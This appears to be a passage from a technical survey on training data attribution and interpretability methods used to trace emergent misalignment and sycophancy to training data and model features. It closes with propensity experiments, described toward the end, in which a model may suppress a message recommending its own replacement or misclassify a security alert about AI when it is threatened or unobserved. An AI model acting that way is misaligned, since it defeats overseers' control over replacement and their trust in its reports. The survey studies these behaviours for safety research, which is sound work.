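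They also compared edits of different facts. One feature that promotes French words appeared in four of 25 edits, all about French facts, so it plausibly carries relevant knowledge. Another appeared in 12 edits of unrelated facts, at the position where the editing method writes its change, so it is probably an artifact of the method. Both features could score consistently across paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower prompt, so distinguishing them requires comparing edits of unrelated facts.

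In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) build attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the model's next word. Their example is a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and continues with the neutral word "removed". Their graph explains how the model came to represent the toxicity, whereas an ordinary graph would explain why the model predicted "removed".

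The two kinds of graph contained different features. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features found only in the toxicity-probe graphs reduced the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Ablating features found only in the next-word graphs always changed the word but barely affected the probe score. A researcher who used next-word graphs to explain toxicity detection could therefore miss many of the features involved.

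Palit and colleagues found that the probe graphs for different prompts shared a core of features that became active early and persisted through the layers, but differed outside that core. Such a core is a better candidate for the concept's mechanism than the features from any one prompt. In the copying experiment, the strict core likewise contained a disproportionately large share of the heads that copy earlier text and few of the heads that attend mainly to the first token.

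If every toxic prompt quotes someone, the core could also include a feature for quotation. Building graphs for polite messages in the same quoted format would show which features depend on the toxicity.

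## Tracing a behavior to training examples without matching its topic

A developer whose chatbot flatters students could use training data attribution to look for the training examples that taught it to flatter, then remove or rewrite them. If the search returns physics textbooks because the query was about an essay on Newton's laws, removing them will make the chatbot worse at physics and leave the flattery in place.

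### The influence function

The most direct test is to remove one training example, retrain the model and check whether the query's completion has become less likely. Researchers measure this with the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text. Retraining a language model once per training example is far too expensive, so the influence function estimates the result from the trained model. For a training example *z* and a query *q*,

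influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

where L is the loss and ∇ its gradient with respect to the model's weights. Training on *z* pushes the weights in the direction opposite to ∇L(*z*), which lowers the loss on *z*. The *Hessian*, *H*, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights move in each direction. Where it curves sharply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so multiplying by *H*⁻¹ shrinks the push. The remaining factor, ∇L(*q*), converts the shift in the weights into a change in the query's loss. A positive score means that removing *z* would make the query less likely.

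The formula comes from giving *z* a small extra weight ε in training. At the new optimum, the gradient of the average loss and ε∇L(*z*) must sum to zero. Close to the old optimum, the gradient of the average loss is about *H* times the shift in the model's weights, so the shift is about −ε*H*⁻¹∇L(*z*). Removing *z* from the *n* training examples means setting ε to −1/*n*, which raises the query's loss by about the influence divided by *n*.

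This argument assumes that training reached a true minimum, which rarely happens with language models. The Hessian is also too large to compute in full, with 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 100 million weights, so researchers approximate it. GradSim leaves it out and compares the two gradients directly. TrackStar estimates it from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it layer by layer from smaller matrices. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to approximation errors, incomplete training, and the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behavior.

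### How the topic gets into the score

The loss on a reply is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the loss is too. In a forty-token reply to the physics essay, "brilliant" contributes one term, while "momentum", "force" and ordinary grammar contribute most of the others.

Suppose the query's gradient has a flattery part of length 1 and a physics part of length 3, at right angles to each other, and ignore the Hessian. A training example that flatters a poet, with a gradient of length 1 along the flattery direction, scores 1, while a textbook passage with a gradient of length 1 along the physics direction scores 3. Both scores are correct for the reply as a whole, which depends more on the textbook passage, but the researcher wanted to explain only the flattery.

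The Hessian reduces the influence of some incidental context, because it shrinks directions that matter throughout the training data, such as basic grammar. It has much less effect on a topic or sentence frame that the queries share. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They found that the top results for their factual prompts still tended to "largely mimic the task template", so they estimated the Hessian mostly from the queries' own gradients. This shrank about 1,000 of 65,536 directions.

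This correction works for facts because the queries share a template and differ in the fact. When the queries are all examples of one behavior, such as flattering replies, they also share the behavior, so the correction could shrink that too.

### Early comparisons with keyword search

Researchers first tested these methods on *fact tracing*, the search for training passages that taught a model a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first quantitative benchmark for this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They tested two kinds of methods, one based on gradients and the other on the model's internal representations, against BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. BM25 found the right passages with higher precision than either kind, even though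 it doesn't use the model.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced another gradient method and tested it on the same benchmark. These early tests were fairly easy because each method had to pick the right passages from among only about 300 distractors. Chang and colleagues' own version of TRAK scored 0.401 in that setting, on a scale where 1 means a correct passage always ranks first. It scored 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset.

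*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) compared queries with the training passages ranked as most influential for them. In one query, an AI assistant asks not to be shut down and says it would like to "continue existing". For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little connection to its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the query but were closer in theme. In the first, a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Larger models may therefore be less prone to surface matches, although the team searched only a fraction of the training data.

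Chang and colleagues distinguished passages that state a fact from passages that make the model more likely to produce it, which earlier benchmarks had treated as the same. They measured a passage's effect on the model with a *tail-patch* test, training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording the change in the answer's probability. In an 8-billion-parameter model, BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better at finding passages that raised the answer's probability. Some of those passages did not contain the fact but reinforced a common name or a typical kind of answer. BM25's advantage therefore depends partly on the assumption that a model learns a fact from passages that state it.

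### Removing a property and retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues tested that assumption by training GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once on a full corpus and once on the same corpus without any sentence that their filters identified as having a certain property. They then kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Unless chance differences between training runs explain these results, the removed sentences must have mattered for those items.

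Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The team ranked training sentences by the *influence contrast*,

contrast(*z*) = influence(*z*, correct) − influence(*z*, incorrect)

The method applies a matched contrast to the query. A training sentence about boys or injuries affects both members of the pair about equally, so its contrast is close to zero.

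In most settings, sentences with the property had a higher average contrast than other sentences. The exceptions were "anymore"-type words with GradSim, and reflexive pronouns with GradSim and K-FAC. One likely reason for the reflexive exceptions is that many of the removed sentences contain "herself". These sentences have the property but favor the incorrect sentence in the example above, so their contrast is negative.

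A developer, however, reads the top of a list for one query. The table shows what share of the top ten sentences had the property, for the best influence method on the largest models.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
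| Order of question words | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed public texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same format | 26% | Lower |

BM25 scored perfectly because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the contrast reduces the keyword search to those words, and the team counted sentences with a reflexive pronoun as hits. For facts, the same subtraction hurts BM25. "Paris" appears in both sentences and cancels, so the search returns any sentence that mentions France. BM25 improved substantially when the team ranked by the correct sentence alone.

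For the influence methods, contrasting the correct sentence with an incorrect one was essential for reflexives and for words that need a negation. For the other properties, ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results. A developer investigating a real output often has no matching incorrect sentence to subtract, and these results suggest that the effect of lacking one depends on the property.

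Most of the remaining sentences in the top ten were related to the property. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Among the hits for reflexives and question words, fewer than 3% involved a different form from the one in the query, compared with about 30% for words that need a negation. The hits for a query with "himself" were therefore mostly other sentences with "himself", so the experiment can't separate learning the grammar from learning the word.

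### Facts that survive the removal

Facts were harder to isolate. The team removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that name was not too common. The Wikipedia model answered correctly for roughly 660 of the facts that its corpus supported, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of those. It evidently didn't need the removed sentences for the other 60%, perhaps because it could guess a likely answer from related text.

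For the 261 facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to their choice to divide each gradient by its length, which gives a name in a three-word fragment far more weight than the same name in a long sentence.

A sentence that mentions only Paris looks like incidental context, and the team counted it as a miss. But their filter often removed such sentences along with those that mention both names, so we can't tell from retraining which kind taught the model the fact. The low precision for facts may partly reflect a strict definition of a hit. Testing this would require a third model, trained without the sentences that mention both names but with those that mention only one.

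The experiment used small models and one training run per setting, and influence estimates vary with the random order of the training examples. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim did worst throughout. Approximating the Hessian therefore seems worthwhile.

### Replacing the query's loss with a concept

Flattery has no single word that could be swapped to make an incorrect twin. Kowal and colleagues instead change what the influence function explains. Their method, Concept Influence, takes a direction *v* in the activations that represents the behavior, such as a probe or an SAE feature, and replaces the query's loss with the strength of that direction on the query, *v* · *a*(*q*):

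score(*z*) = −∇[*v* · *a*(*q*)] · *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

The minus sign makes the score positive when training on *z* strengthens the concept. "Momentum" now affects the score only through its effect on the concept's activation, not through its own probability.

Two cheaper methods follow from further approximations. Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix of derivatives of the activation on text *x* with respect to the weights, and let *d* be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its activation. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is *J*(*q*)ᵀ*v* and the training example's gradient is *J*(*z*)ᵀ*d*. If *H* is replaced by the identity matrix, the score becomes

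score(*z*) ≈ −*v*ᵀ *J*(*q*) *J*(*z*)ᵀ *d*

Treating *J*(*q*)*J*(*z*)ᵀ as the identity too leaves −*v* · *d*. The vector −*d* points in the direction in which the activation would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the difference between the activation on the training answer and the activation on the answer the model would have given anyway. This gives *Projection Difference*, which earlier work on persona directions had already used:

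score(*z*) = *v* · [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)]

Dropping the second term gives *Vector Filter*, which simply measures how strongly the concept is active on the training example.

The last two steps are rough, and they also change how incidental context affects the ranking. Neither formula now includes the query, so its topic has no influence, but the training example's topic still can. Projection Difference cancels much of that influence by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Vector Filter makes no such comparison, so a training example can score highly just because its subject matter activates the direction.

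### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow from training on narrow bad examples. Their four datasets contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect math solutions, but half the examples in each were harmless. They ranked the examples by their effect on an "evil" direction, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest and had another model rate how evil its answers were.

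Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Removing its top-ranked examples lowered the evil score, and training on only its top 10% to 20% could produce a higher score than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave an evil score near 1 out of 100, and training on the selected examples gave one about ten times as high. The conclusions largely held for a Llama model and for sycophancy.

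Only the approximations are faster than ordinary influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence, but 142 with Projection Difference and 57 with Vector Filter, which makes Vector Filter about 20 times faster than influence functions. Both approximations also beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the math mistakes, presumably because a wrong step in a math solution doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model worse behaved.

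Vector Filter did best on an ordinary dataset of conversations with an assistant, 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the whole dataset raised its conversational skill score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest led to the same skill score but an evil score of 0.8.

### Whether a confounded direction moves the problem

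The accuracy of Concept Influence depends on its direction, which may be confounded, just as several lie detectors were confounded by instruction-following. For example, if part of a flattery direction represents essays, training examples about essays will rank highly.

A confound in *v* is in one respect worse than the original problem. Averaging over varied queries shrinks the effect of their topics, but it doesn't shrink the effect of the confound, because *v* is the same for every query. But a researcher can check one direction far more thoroughly than hundreds of queries, for example with test sets that separate the concept from each suspected confound.

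The retraining experiments rule out some confounds. Each dataset mixed good and bad examples from the same domain, so a direction that responded only to medicine could not have separated good medical advice from bad, though one that responded to a callous or overconfident tone could have. If the direction did respond to tone, removing the callous examples might lower the evil score either because tone is part of the cause or because those examples also tend to contain the worst advice.

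The revenge query from the first section shows how hard this is to judge by reading. Concept Influence returned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality instead of legal terms and tax relief, mostly from the malicious half of the data. These themes are closer to malice, but they are still topics, and a historian can write about slavery without malice. Kowal and colleagues also report that the top theme under Concept Influence scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top theme under ordinary influence functions. That ratio is not very informative, because one method measures changes in an activation and the other measures changes in a loss.

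Agreement among the concept-based methods does not confirm that a direction captures the intended concept, either. Their rankings mostly correlated better with one another than with the rankings from ordinary influence functions, but they all used the same *v*, so a confound in *v* would make them agree.

### Averaging over questions about bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, kept the ordinary influence function but built the query from many answers. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and other copies on bad advice about cars or education. They then asked 44 questions on other matters, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. For each question, they sampled ten answers, and another model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 9. The query gradient is

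sum over all answers of (rating − average rating for that question) × gradient of the answer

If three answers to a question have ratings of 0, 6 and 9, their average is 5, and subtracting it gives weights of −5, 1 and 4. The weights add up to zero, so anything present equally in all three answers, such as English grammar or the subject of the question, cancels. Adding up the results over 44 questions then reduces the effect of anything specific to one question. The contrast between good and bad answers is still not fully matched, because the bad ones may also be shorter or blunter.

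The team checked the rankings by retraining, with 12 runs per experiment. The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Choosing which examples to remove by their length or training loss had little effect.

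The ranking seems to partly reflect how wrong and how confident the advice is. In one of the most influential examples, a digital strategist is advised to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. In one of the least influential, an engineer with 14 years of experience is advised to take a beginners' course. The researchers also had a model rate examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar qualities, but the ratings correlated only moderately with influence and were less useful than influence for choosing training data.

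To see how much the choice of questions matters, Paulo and colleagues built rankings from 22, 36 or all 44 questions. They divided the training data into tenths by each ranking and trained a model on each tenth. The three rankings gave very similar results on the full set of questions, even though the smallest ranking used only half of them. This doesn't show how few questions would be enough, because doubling the number of questions reduces the random error in an average only by a factor of about 1.4.

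They also built a separate ranking from each of three groups of questions, which covered the model's persona and worldview, everyday interpersonal advice, and safety and harm. Each ranking still predicted misalignment on the other groups, but slightly less well than on its own group. A small part of each ranking is therefore specific to the kind of question, and a researcher who used only safety questions would overstate some examples' importance for misalignment in general.

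These results show less about topic than they may seem to. All the training examples in a run covered one subject, and almost none of the questions did, so there was little surface overlap that the influence function could pick up. A harder test of aggregation would use a training set that covers many subjects, including burning oil, and has bad advice in only some of the examples.

### Textual relevance and measured effect

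A developer who reads the top results will tend to trust those that resemble the query. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading this resemblance can be. LoRIF is an influence method that compresses gradients so that it can store more detail about each one. They compared it with LoGRA, an earlier influence method, and RepSim, which retrieves the examples whose activations are most similar to the query's. For 1,000 queries to OLMo-3-7B, they had a language model rate the relevance of each method's top result from 1 to 5, and they applied a tail-patch test to the top eight results.

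| Method | Tail-patch score | Rated relevance |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.986 | 3.04 |
| LoGRA | 0.546 | 2.49 |
| RepSim | 0.144 | 2.83 |

The training examples RepSim retrieved looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect in the tail-patch test. That test favors influence methods because it takes one small gradient step, whose effect is roughly the product of gradients that these methods estimate. Retraining is a fairer test. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small 100 times, each on a random half of its training data, and checked how well each method's scores predicted the changes in the model's outputs. The correlation was 0.01 for RepSim, 0.31 for LoGRA and 0.34 for LoRIF.

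Some results that look irrelevant may be errors rather than hidden causes, though. For a question about group theory, LoGRA's top result was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF's was a problem about matrices. LoRIF improved on LoGRA in both relevance and effect, so some of LoGRA's odd results probably came from its cruder compression.

Paulo and colleagues similarly found that an example's harmfulness label did not fully predict its effect on the model. In a dataset of half good and half bad advice, the harmfulness classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Yet removing the top 20% of examples by influence led to slightly less misalignment than removing the top 20% by WildGuard score. Influence scores also worked best on the model used to compute them. A method based only on the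 text would miss such differences between models because it would rank the examples identically for every model.

Repeated text in assistant training data can mislead keyword search. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks and found little agreement between methods based on gradients, activations and words. When they read some of the results, the keyword method BM25 often seemed to match examples because of repeated instructions or persona templates. Gradient methods tended to group examples with a similar structure or kind of answer, such as refusals and statements about the model's knowledge cutoff.

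Tail-patch and retraining tests can still credit a training example for matching the response's topic, because both usually measure the probability of the whole response. A physics textbook would pass either test for the flattering reply by making the word "momentum" more likely. To show that a training example contributes to flattery, a researcher has to measure flattery itself after retraining, preferably on essays about other subjects, as Kowal and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues did for misalignment.

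In the *LoRIF* paper, both LoRIF and LoGRA ranked the same training example first for many sensitive queries that did not resemble it, including a legal case about negligence and a request to write about verbal abuse. In the example, the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes the discriminatory monologue the user asked for. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learned from it to add a disclaimer and then comply. But Chang and colleagues note that examples with unusually large gradients can rank highly for many unrelated queries, which is why TrackStar divides each gradient by its length. Retraining without the example and counting how often the model still complies after a disclaimer would help distinguish the two explanations.

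## Comparing good and bad completions of the same prompt

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI combined matched contrasts with averaging to find the SAE features behind misaligned replies.

OpenAI researchers had previously compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, selected the features whose activation differed most, and steered with each one. That approach requires two closely related models, and the features that differ most do not necessarily cause the behavior. The newer method requires only one model, as long as it sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt.

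### The attribution score

For a feature with direction *d*, the score at token *t* of the prompt is

score = −(*g*ₜ · *d*) × ((*a*ₜ − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a*ₜ is the activation at that token, *ā* is the average activation over a large set of prompts, and *g*ₜ is the gradient of the completion's loss with respect to *a*ₜ. The first factor, with its minus sign, is how much the completion's log-probability would rise per unit increase in the feature. The second is how far the feature is above its average. Their product estimates how much log-probability the completion would lose if the researcher set the feature to its average.

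A high score normally means that the feature is active and makes the completion more likely. But a feature that makes the completion less likely can also rank highly if it is weaker than usual, because the product of two negative factors is positive.

A gradient alone can rank a feature highly even when it is absent from the prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend using gradients to find features that could cause a completion, and attribution to find features that did cause it. For the same reason, they prefer to use completions sampled from the model rather than text from another source.

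As with token gradients, a feature that has already raised the probability of praise to a plateau gets almost no credit, even if removing the feature would end the praise.

Such errors can be large. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient-based estimates with exact interventions on 100 indirect-object prompts. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, their correlation was 0.006. Replacing the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation raised it to 0.956.

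*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from nonlinear responses later in the network. Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a second-order term, and they treat a term that is large relative to the original estimate as a warning. In Pythia-410M, this warning flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but most of the warnings were false alarms.

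These tests mainly covered attention heads, neurons and whole layers, so the error may differ for SAE features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the basic estimate and then checked the top-ranked features by steering. Steering can identify features that don't affect the behavior, but it can't find a cause that the estimate ranked too low to test.

### Subtracting, then averaging

The researchers compute the score for a completion with the behavior, subtract the score for a completion without it, and average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many prompts and pairs. Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical. Only the gradients differ:

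difference = −((*g*ₜ − *g*′ₜ) · *d*) × ((*a*ₜ − *ā*) · *d*)

where *g*′ₜ is the gradient for the completion without the behavior. A feature that makes both completions equally more likely gets zero, however active it is.

This invented example has two essays and two features. Each entry is the feature's distance from its average, multiplied by its effect per unit on the reply's log-probability.

| Essay and reply | Physics feature | Praise feature |
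|---|---|---|
| Physics, flattering | 4 × 1.5 = 6.0 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Physics, candid | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 |
| **Physics, difference** | **2.4** | **2.0** |
| History, flattering | −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 |
| History, candid | −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 | 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8 |
| **History, difference** | **0.0** | **1.8** |
| **Average difference** | **1.2** | **1.9** |

On the physics essay, the physics feature still ranks first after subtraction, because the flattering reply happens to contain more about Newton's laws. It also ranks first, by about 3.0 to 1.1, if we average the two flattering replies without subtracting. If we both subtract and average, the praise feature ranks first. If physics came up in only one of 35 essays, the physics feature's average difference would fall to about 0.07.

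The averaging works because an SAE feature has the same direction at every token of every prompt, whereas a word like "Newton" has no counterpart in the history essay.

### Misaligned advice and undesirable validation

In their first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions and kept the 100 features with the largest average difference in attribution. Many of these features promote words related to misalignment, such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

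The team then steered with each feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model and amplifying it in a separate model that showed no misalignment. GPT-5 graded the new completions. The second case study followed the same procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

For comparison, they tested the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and the aligned one. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer the model toward or away from the behavior, and their average effect was larger.

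Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, provide independent evidence that activation difference is a poor guide. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and compared them with copies trained on good advice in the same field. Most of the 200 features whose activation rose or fell furthest had no apparent connection to alignment, and many responded to the structure of the conversation or to single tokens. A feature's rank also did not correlate with its effect in steering.

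But this makes activation difference a weak baseline. Vetter and colleagues improved on it by using the features' descriptions to pick about 30 promising features per model. In the three models with a random baseline, steering with these features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same top 200. Comparing attribution with such a hand-picked list would show more clearly how much attribution adds.

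### The "provocative" feature

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both of OpenAI's case studies. It also had the strongest steering effect on both behaviors, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the model showed no misalignment before steering.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". According to GPT-5, the texts that activate it most are long, often emotional political arguments, and steering with it makes the model's replies aggressive and incendiary.

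Both behaviors may share a cause. A model inclined toward extreme statements might endorse both its own harmful ideas and a user's bad ones. Alternatively, the behaviors may share a style. If the misaligned and the validating completions were both more heated than their counterparts, a feature for heated prose would score highly in both comparisons, even if it were unrelated to the harmful content or the validation.

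Comparing the pairs can't rule this out. The researchers matched the completions by prompt but don't describe matching them by tone, length or vocabulary, so a difference in tone that recurs in most pairs would survive the averaging.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, show how much a comparison of completions can reflect their style. They told Qwen2.5-7B to be sycophantic or honest and ranked features by the ratio of their activation in the two sets of replies. The top feature from an SAE trained on averages over whole replies was for friendly farewells. The sixth feature from an ordinary SAE was for exclamation marks and other sentence-ending punctuation.

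The ordinary SAE's top feature for sycophancy was one for harmful text from "jailbroken" AIs, whose users have got them to ignore their safety rules. The same feature ranked second in the contrasts for evil and hallucination. All three contrasts compared instructions to behave badly with instructions to behave well, and the feature may have picked up that difference. These contrasts are looser than OpenAI's because the instructions differ as well as the replies, but they show that a feature can rank near the top for several behaviors without being specific to any of them.

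The steering results also do not show whether the provocative feature causes misalignment or only a heated style, because a grader may rate violent rhetoric as misaligned whatever the model recommends. A better test would sample many completions of each prompt, rate how heated they are, and pair misaligned completions with equally heated aligned ones. If the provocative feature still ranked first, a difference in tone could not explain its rank. Comparing heated and calm completions that are equally aligned would show how much tone alone raises the score.

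### What a feature can do and what it did

A feature that produces real misalignment when amplified may not have caused the misalignment under study, because steering can push a model well beyond what its training did. In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues found that amplifying a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on harmful advice had produced at most 35%.

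They also tried the reverse, suppressing features in the misaligned models. Suppressing some features worked well, and suppressing one reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1%. But suppressing the features that induced the most misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it. How strongly a feature can produce a behavior is therefore a poor guide to its role in a model that already has the behavior.

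Suppression is better evidence, and many of the features that Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose by attribution passed that test. But subtracting a direction can push a feature below its normal range. Subtracting "provocative" might make any reply milder, regardless of what had made it harmful.

The attribution score comes closer to measuring what a feature did, since it uses the feature's actual activation on the prompt, but it only estimates the effect of holding the feature at its average value. The direct test is to hold the feature there and count how often the misaligned model still misbehaves on new prompts.

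### Directions built from paired answers

*Don't Blame The Preferences*, from November 2026, uses much more tightly matched pairs. Each prompt gives a person's biography and opinion, asks a question about that opinion, and offers answers A and B. The researchers append the letter that agrees with the person in one copy and the other letter in a second copy. They then average the difference in activation at that letter over 450 pairs:

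*v* = average of [*a*(prompt, sycophantic letter) − *a*(prompt, other letter)]

The two copies in each pair differ in a single token, so they can't differ in length or tone. The sycophantic answer is A in exactly half of the pairs, which cancels any simple preference for a letter.

In this approach, the researchers supply the answer letters instead of sampling them, and compare the model's activations after it has read each one. The comparison shows how the model represents the two answers, but unlike attribution, it doesn't show what in the prompt made one of them more likely.

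The team tested the direction on 20 open-ended prompts, such as one asking for praise of a bad wedding toast. Steering with it at layer 15 raised a sycophancy rating (out of 100) from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 49 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 35 in OLMo 3. Random directions of the same size changed the ratings by 4 points or less on average.

On the A/B questions, steering SmolLM3 in either direction made it less sycophantic. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.83 to 0.65 with positive steering and to 0.57 with negative steering. Two thirds of the questions offered "Agree" as A and "Disagree" as B. Positive steering raised the log-odds of A over B by about 3.5 on average, whichever answer matched the biography.

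When the researchers swapped the order of the options, the same steering favored B by about 1.4. If the effects of wording and letter add up, about 2.5 of the original 3.5 came from the wording of the options and 1.1 from the letter. The letter had this effect even though the researchers had balanced the letters in the training pairs.

The push came from adding the direction to the prompt's tokens. When the team steered only the assistant's turn, the push almost disappeared, along with most of the effect on sycophancy. The team can't resolve the question with the open-ended prompts, because the user seeks agreement in all of them. The set would need to include questions whose flattering answer is "no", such as "My essay doesn't need any changes, does it?"

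Without balancing, a steering direction can track the answer letters almost entirely, rather than their meanings. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from matched situations in which the right answer was A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. When they reassigned the letters but kept the same directions, steering favored the old letters more than the intended meanings in all five new arrangements. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the effect on the letters.

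On a different dataset of moral judgments, steering followed the meaning instead, so the result depends on the task. Gao and colleagues also tested a published sycophancy direction on two Llama 2 models. It slightly lowered sycophancy on multiple-choice questions but raised it in open-ended answers.

Another useful check is to steer on questions the model already answers correctly. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, a direction appeared to fix a small Llama model's failure to recognize contradictions. On statements that did follow from each other, steering with it reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because it simply made the model answer "contradiction".

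*Don't Blame The Preferences* also scores training data with its direction, by averaging the activations over each training answer and projecting the average onto *v*. Like Vector Filter in the previous section, this scoring leaves out the comparison between good and bad completions of the same prompt. The highest-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad". One typical example from a high-scoring dataset is a math problem, with no flattery in it, about how much Mr. Johnson will spend at a swimming pool.

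The four highest-scoring datasets for each model all come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers before preference training. That ranking is weak evidence about where sycophancy comes from. The study's benchmark results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the direction. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

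To restore the contrast in preference data, the researchers subtracted the rejected reply's score from the preferred reply's score for the same prompt. Preferred replies scored higher on average in all three model families, so preference training favors whatever the direction represents, which may be sycophancy, agreement or a cheerful tone.

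## Editing prompts and environments to find out why a model acted

Prompt experiments can also test why a model acted as it did. If an AI assistant hides a message after learning that its company may replace it, a researcher can run the model many times with and without the mention of replacement and compare how often the assistant hides the message.

### Twelve factors set at random

The UK AI Security Institute has done this on a large scale. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments in which a model could take an *unsanctioned* action, one that goes against norms or human intentions and that nobody asked for. In one environment, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the AI. In another, it filters spam and can misclassify a security alert about AI. A second model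 checked each run against a written description of the action.

The team varied 12 factors. Six were *strategic*, meaning that they should matter to an AI pursuing goals of its own:

- whether the AI has a stated goal
- whether its values conflict with those of the humans
- whether it faces a threat such as replacement
- whether humans will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything
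- whether its reasoning is private

The other six were non-strategic. Three were instructions about avoiding misaligned behavior, acting independently, and reasoning in a particular way. The rest were the amount of irrelevant content, the date of the scenario, and the name of the tag where the model writes its reasoning.

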